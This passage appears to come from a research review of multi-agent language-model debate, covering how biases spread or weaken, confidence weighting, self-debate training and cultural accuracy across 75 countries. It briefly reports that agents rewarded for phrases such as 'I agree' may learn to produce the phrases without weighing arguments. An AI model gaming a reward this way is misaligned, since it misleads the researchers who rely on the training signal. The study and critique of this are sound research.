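The differences between models partly carried over to a second topic, a four-day working week. The ranking by final dispersion was similar (rank correlation 0.83), but the range narrowed from 0.08–0.36 on subsidies to 0.11–0.25. With GPT-4.1, opinions had stayed well apart on subsidies, but the final dispersion on the second topic was 0.21. The best-fitting equation also changed for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both topics concern economic policy, so the ranking might not hold for religion or abortion.

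The researchers retested five models with 20 agents and 40 rounds, and the models behaved much as before. But most results come from only three to five runs, which is enough to distinguish 0.08 from 0.36 but not GPT-4.1's 0.34 from Claude Sonnet 5's 0.36.

The models also change quickly. OpenAI published *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) in June and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and both models already have successors. In Chen's experiment, agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points almost evenly between the groups after ordinary play, so labels might affect newer models less.

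A more basic limit is that every agent in a group ran the same model. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) compared same-model and mixed pairs in 480 debates about whether people are the main cause of climate change. One agent had an assigned position and the other had none. Over 20 rounds, the gap between them, on a scale from 0 to 6, narrowed by 1.26 points when both ran GPT-6 Luna. It narrowed by 0.25 when both ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a change that could be due to chance. In mixed pairs, the gap widened by 0.83 when Gemini had the assigned position and by 0.70 when Luna did.

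In the mixed pairs, Luna and Gemini agents shifted in opposite directions. Luna agents with an assigned position moved about 1.2 points towards human causation, whichever model they faced. Gemini agents paired with Luna moved 0.8 to 0.9 points away from it. Without a no-discussion control, it is unclear whether the Gemini agents were reacting against Luna or would have drifted anyway. In either case, one could not have predicted the result from the same-model debates.

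Models may also differ in how much attention they attract in a mixed group. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built small social networks from several models and counted the comments each agent's posts received. With four models in the network, the model behind an agent explained 32% of the variation in comments and its persona explained 6%. Agents running gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments in networks of two or three models. The study did not measure opinions, but a bias could have more chances to spread if the model that holds it attracts more comments.

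## When repeated exchange weakens a bias

Exchange can also weaken a bias if at least one agent has a better answer and the others can tell that it is better. Suppose each of five agents independently gives a biased answer 70% of the time. All five will give it on 17% of questions, and at least one will give a different answer on the other 83%. If each agent gives the biased answer 95% of the time, all five will give it on 77% of questions, leaving no alternative to debate. A strong bias is therefore hard to correct even among agents that judge arguments very well.

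Different models are more likely to supply an alternative because they make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had six models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. For each pair of models, always choosing the correct one when they disagreed would have led to 18–77% fewer mistakes than using the better model alone, but it is hard to know which one is correct.

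### Checkable and contested questions

When a question has a known answer, researchers can test whether debate corrects agents' errors by measuring accuracy. But accuracy also rises when random errors disappear, so a gain shows that a bias has weakened only if the original errors were mostly in the same direction. Most studies of helpful debate report accuracy without checking the direction of the original errors.

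Researchers cannot use accuracy to measure bias on a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal. But they can test whether debate weakens an agent's tendency to agree with any statement, by having it rate a claim and its negation before and after the debate. Suppose an agent first rates its agreement with the claim at 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, and with the negation at 0.6. Consistent ratings would add up to 0, but these add up to 1.8, so the agent tends to agree with whatever it reads. If the sum falls to 0.4 after a debate, and does not fall without one, debate has weakened that tendency, whichever side the agent ends up on. This test cannot detect a lean towards one side of the abortion question, so researchers still need a reference point to measure that.

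### More varied first answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to make a good answer more likely to be present at the start. For each question, they collected ten answers from one model and started the debate from a set of five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. They prove that this raises the chance of a right result, assuming that debates succeed at least as often when they start from more distinct answers.

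That assumption can fail. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. Five answers picked at random would include 3.5 right ones on average, but the most varied five would include only two. Debate would not make up for this worse start in the belief-count model, where it leaves the average belief unchanged. Now suppose seven of the ten give the same biased answer and the other three all differ, with one of them right. Picking the most varied five cuts the biased answer's share from 70% to 40% and raises the right answer's share from 10% to 20%. The method should therefore help most when the model's usual answer is wrong, so it should work better against a shared bias than against occasional mistakes.

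In tests on six sets of questions, debates that started from varied answers beat a simple vote by an average of 0.6 percentage points with Qwen2.5 7B and 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. But on the full MMLU test of general knowledge, they did about two points worse than the vote with both models.

Zhu and colleagues also report that picking answers for variety raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91% for Qwen. This gain looks too large. A single Qwen answer was right about 75% of the time, so the other four added only about four points, or one point each on average. Each extra answer is less likely than the last to be the first right one, so five more could raise the share by at most about five points, to 84%. Unless the figures come from different questions or settings, something other than the selection must have contributed.

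Without any selection, the variety of first answers hardly predicted whether debate would help. Over 26,624 questions, the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety explained less than 1% of the differences for either model. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 left the average number of different answers at about 1.4, partly because Qwen often gave the same answer in another language.

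### Confidence that tracks correctness

Once a good answer is present, the other agents need a reason to give it more weight. Confidence can supply one. Take again the agent with counts of 3 right and 2 wrong, whose belief in the right answer is 0.60. It then reads three right answers and two wrong ones. With equal weights, its belief stays at 6/10. If the right answers come with more confidence and each counts 1.5, its belief becomes

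(3 + 4.5) / (5 + 4.5 + 2) = 0.65.

If the wrong answers are the confident ones, it becomes

(3 + 3) / (5 + 3 + 3) = 0.55.

If all five are equally confident, it stays at 0.60, whether their confidence is high or low. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that belief in the right answer rises on average if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

Language models do not reliably meet this condition. Zhu and colleagues compared the confidence, from 0 to 10, that models stated for right and wrong answers to a set of hard questions. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 58% of the time with Qwen and 64% with Llama. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. Training that rewarded confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones raised these figures to 75% and 76%. Further training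 taught the agents to use one another's confidence when they revised their answers.

The table gives the average accuracy over the six sets, for five agents and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
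| Training with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied answers, training with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The fairest test of confidence compares the two kinds of training when both start from varied answers. In that comparison, confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. The debating agents' lead over the vote is harder to interpret because they had trained on questions from the same sources as four of the six tests, while the voting agents had no training. A vote among the trained agents would show how much of the lead came from the debate.

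As a side effect of the training, some agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues began to reward phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", but an agent can learn to write such phrases without learning to weigh an argument.

The main limitation for bias is that a model's confidence may reflect the default view instead of the truth. A model may be surer of a stereotype it has learned than of the correct answer, and weighting by confidence would then spread the stereotype. The training requires an answer key, so researchers cannot use it directly to fix this problem on contested questions.

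### Training on one's own disagreements

*Learning from Self-Debate*, whose theory adds an agent's private critique to the belief counts, also describes a way to improve that critique. *Learning from Self-Debate* trains a single model in four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The training program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
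3. The model reads both, in random order so that it can't learn to favour a position, and writes a new solution that resolves the conflict.
4. A right final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −1. The model receives the same rewards for its original solutions, so it also learns to solve problems alone.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the same problems. Five agents then voted on four mathematics tests before and after one round of debate.

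| Model and training | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 |

A round of debate added 1.7 to 4.9 points after self-debate training, compared with −0.6 to 0.8 after ordinary training. More computation does not explain the difference, since a Qwen3 4B model still reached 55.8% when its self-debate training stopped early and used fewer resources than ordinary training.

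The agents' switches between answers show that they became better at telling good solutions from bad ones. With Qwen3 4B, switches from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, and switches from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Debate therefore raised the agents' average accuracy by 7.2 points, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 3.5 points. Agents tend to make the same mistakes after reading one another's solutions, so the vote can no longer cancel those mistakes out. On the MATH500 test, the vote's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.9% even though more agents switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

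The skill carried over only weakly to other subjects. On four tests of common sense, medicine and human preferences, debate lowered the scores of the ordinarily trained agents by 1.2 points and raised those of the self-debate agents by 0.2. The preference test, where the "right" answer is the reply that people liked better, is the closest to a contested question. On that test, debate slightly lowered the accuracy of the self-debate agents, from 49.5% to 48.9%.

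### Debating only when unsure

Yoa and colleagues instead use confidence to decide when to debate. One agent, the leader, answers alone. If its confidence is high, the process stops. If not, another agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, a supporting agent gives its view, followed if necessary by an expert. Only the leader takes in other agents' views, and only one at a time.

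The method measures the leader's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, rather than by asking the leader how sure it is. It flags the answer if any word's probability was too low or if the model spread probability too widely across possible words. On MATH-500, answers whose least likely word had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.50.

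Yoa and colleagues prove that the method gains at least

share of questions on which the leader is unsure × chance that a consulted agent has a clearly right answer × improvement when it does.

If these were 30%, 60% and 40 percentage points, accuracy would rise by 7.2 points. The proof assumes that the leader does no worse when nobody has a right answer to offer, which is generous because agents often abandon right answers under challenge.

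With Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 80.0% to 87.2%. A vote of seven answers reached 86.4%, and an ordinary debate among three agents reached only 74.8%. The method solved only four more of the 500 problems than the vote, but it used about a fifth as much text as the vote and a tenth as much as the debate.

Skipping debate on confident answers saves money, but it also leaves confident biases uncorrected. About one in seven answers in the most confident group was wrong. A leader that stops at that level of confidence never exposes those answers to criticism, and it would also miss a bias that agents hold firmly as their default view.

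### Competing, agreeing or helping

Agents' goals also affect whether a debate ends in a good answer. Chen and colleagues compared three instructions for pairs of agents checking GPT-4's work. In competitive debate, the agents take opposite sides and try to convince a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, they revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, which the researchers designed, each agent adds evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. Each must also state its confidence and quote the text it relies on, and a program checks the quotes word for word.

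Chen and colleagues argue that competition does not guarantee the judge useful information. If each side argues just as forcefully when it is wrong as when it is right, the judge learns nothing from the arguments. Agents that seek agreement can also lose information, by dropping an objection that would have changed the verdict.

The table gives average scores over ten runs and three checking tasks. The first agent named also acts as the judge when the method needs one.

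| Pair | Better agent alone | Collaborative | Consensus-seeking | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

Competing agents did worst by a wide margin. In the transcripts, they misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. Consensus-seeking agents tended to repeat each other, and when they disagreed at first, the answer they settled on depended little on which was correct. Collaborative agents made the largest share of claims that an independent rater found to be supported. But with a much weaker partner, GPT-4o-mini would have done better alone.

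The score, called F2, needs care because it rewards suspicion. It combines precision P, the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, with recall R, the share of faulty responses that the checker flags:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

In a single run on mathematics problems, the collaborative pair of GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 90.1. Together with the pair's score on the more balanced F1 measure, this implies that it caught every faulty response, but that more than a third of the responses it flagged were fine. A checker biased towards finding fault could score just as well. On F1, averaged over the three tasks, collaboration scored 76.3, consensus-seeking 76.1, competition 60.1 and GPT-4o-mini alone 74.9. Competition is clearly harmful on either measure, but collaboration's advantage over consensus-seeking nearly disappears on F1.

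The collaborative method also changes several things at once, and it skips the debate when the two agents agree from the start. Chen and colleagues let competitive debate skip those cases too, which narrowed the gap between the two methods but did not eliminate it.

### Etiquette in 75 countries

Average accuracy can improve without improving equally for every group of people. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and how much it varied across cultures. They used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, the agents answered yes, no or neither to whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable in that country. Every agent also received a rule of etiquette, which the prompt described as always accurate. The agents therefore mainly had to apply the rule, which gave a question about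 culture a checkable answer.

Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debated in all 21 possible pairs. Each agent answered, commented on the other's answer and then decided again. If the two still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the debate and made the final decision.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.9 |
| One agent after reflecting on its answer | 68.9 |
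| Debating agents, before the judge | 71.7 |
| Debating pair, with the judge | 76.3 |
| Judge alone | 79.2 |

Reflection is a rough control for the effect of discussion. Agents gained 4.8 points by debating, but they would have gained about two of those by reconsidering alone. The judge added nearly as much as the debate did, but on average it would have been more accurate deciding alone. A few pairs matched or slightly beat the judge's accuracy alone. The rule mattered most, since no small model scored above 51% without it.

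Ki and colleagues compared cultures by dividing the accuracy for each of eight groups of countries by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, where the models did best. A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. The average ratio was 0.905 for single agents without the rule, 0.960 with it, 0.969 after reflection and 0.972 after debate, so debate narrowed the gaps only slightly more than reflection did. Compared with single agents that had the rule, debate raised the ratio from 0.937 to 0.952 for African-Islamic countries and from 0.943 to 0.970 for Latin America, but left it almost unchanged for Confucian countries.

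(The paper's text gives 19.1% as the share of Confucian stories on which both agents ended up right. According to the paper's own counts, 19.1% is the share on which both were wrong, and both were right on 65.9%.)

Two pairs had average ratios closer to 1, but ratios above and below 1 can cancel out in an average. Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3, which could choose between reflecting and debating, averaged 0.986. Their ratios ranged from 0.944 to 1.036, however, and differed from 1 by 0.030 on average, slightly more than the 0.028 for debating pairs in general. Gemma 2 and Aya 23 averaged 0.994 and differed from 1 by only 0.012 on average, but Ki and colleagues singled them out as one of the best pairs after seeing the results.

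The study also offers more direct evidence that a bias weakened. The models tended to answer "yes" too readily and did worst on stories where the right answer was "neither". Their accuracy improved the most on those stories, both during debate and during reflection, so they didn't need to hear another agent to improve.

### When extra rounds stop helping

Ki and colleagues ran one of their best pairs, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, for one to five rounds.

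| Accuracy (%) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |

One round gave the best result, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that four more rounds didn't help. Llama's accuracy fell even though the final figure stayed stable. Ki and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to conversations that got stuck in loops. When Llama reflected alone, its accuracy rose from 65.7% after one attempt to 68.9% after three, so the exchange seems to have caused the decline, rather than repetition itself.

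The theory in *Learning from Self-Debate* gives two reasons why later rounds do less. As in the simpler belief-count model, each new answer moves an agent's belief less as its counts grow. Suppose an agent starts with a total count of 5. In each round it adds five answers and one unit of its own critique, and the critique gives 0.3 more to the right answer than the agent's current belief would. Its expected belief then rises by

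0.3 / (5 + 6t)

in round t. That is 2.7 percentage points in the first round, 1.8 in the second and 0.9 in the fifth.

Meanwhile the agents grow more alike, which weakens the vote. If ρ is the correlation between the answers of any two agents, N agents are worth roughly

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five agents count as five when ρ is 0, as 1.7 when it is 0.5 and as 1.1 when it is 0.9. Accuracy should therefore peak when the shrinking gain from critique no longer makes up for the loss of independence. On three of the four mathematics tests it did rise in early rounds and then fall, with both kinds of training.

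Extra rounds can also give a bias more chances to affect the answer. In one MATH500 problem, the agents with the right answer wrote much shorter solutions than those with the wrong one, and over two rounds more agents switched to the wrong answer and its longer reasoning. This is a single example, but it resembles AI judges' preference for padded answers.

The harm from extra rounds depends on the agents' instructions. Chen and colleagues found that more rounds made competitive debate worse but had little effect on collaborative debate. On school mathematics, increasing the number of model calls from four to eight cut the accuracy of competitive debate from 88.4% to 47.4%, while collaborative debate stayed at about 90%.

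Researchers often end a debate when the agents agree or when the leading agent is confident. Both rules save effort, but a group that has settled on a shared bias is also unanimous and confident. To distinguish a shared bias from a sound consensus, researchers have to introduce an answer from outside the group, such as one from a different model, and see whether the agents can give a good reason for rejecting it.

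### Doctors' errors and judges' beliefs

A more direct test starts from a known bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated medical discussions of 16 cases involving cognitive bias and compared the agents' diagnoses with those of humans. Some cases were unpublished, which is useful because a model may have been trained on published ones. With only 16 cases, one diagnosis changes the accuracy by about six percentage points. The comparison with humans also favours the agents if the cases entered the literature because doctors had got them wrong.

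*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single AI adviser. The judges are people with different prior beliefs, and they assess 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Because the subject is contested but the answers can be checked, researchers can see whether arguments from both sides help people who start out wrong.

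Overall accuracy is not enough to show how debate changes the influence of prior belief. Suppose 70 of 100 judges start on the right side of a claim and 30 on the wrong side. If debate corrects ten of the 30 and misleads none of the 70, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. It rises by the same amount if debate corrects 20 and misleads ten. Prior belief loses some influence in both cases, but in the second, the ten misled judges cancel half of the gain among those who started out wrong.
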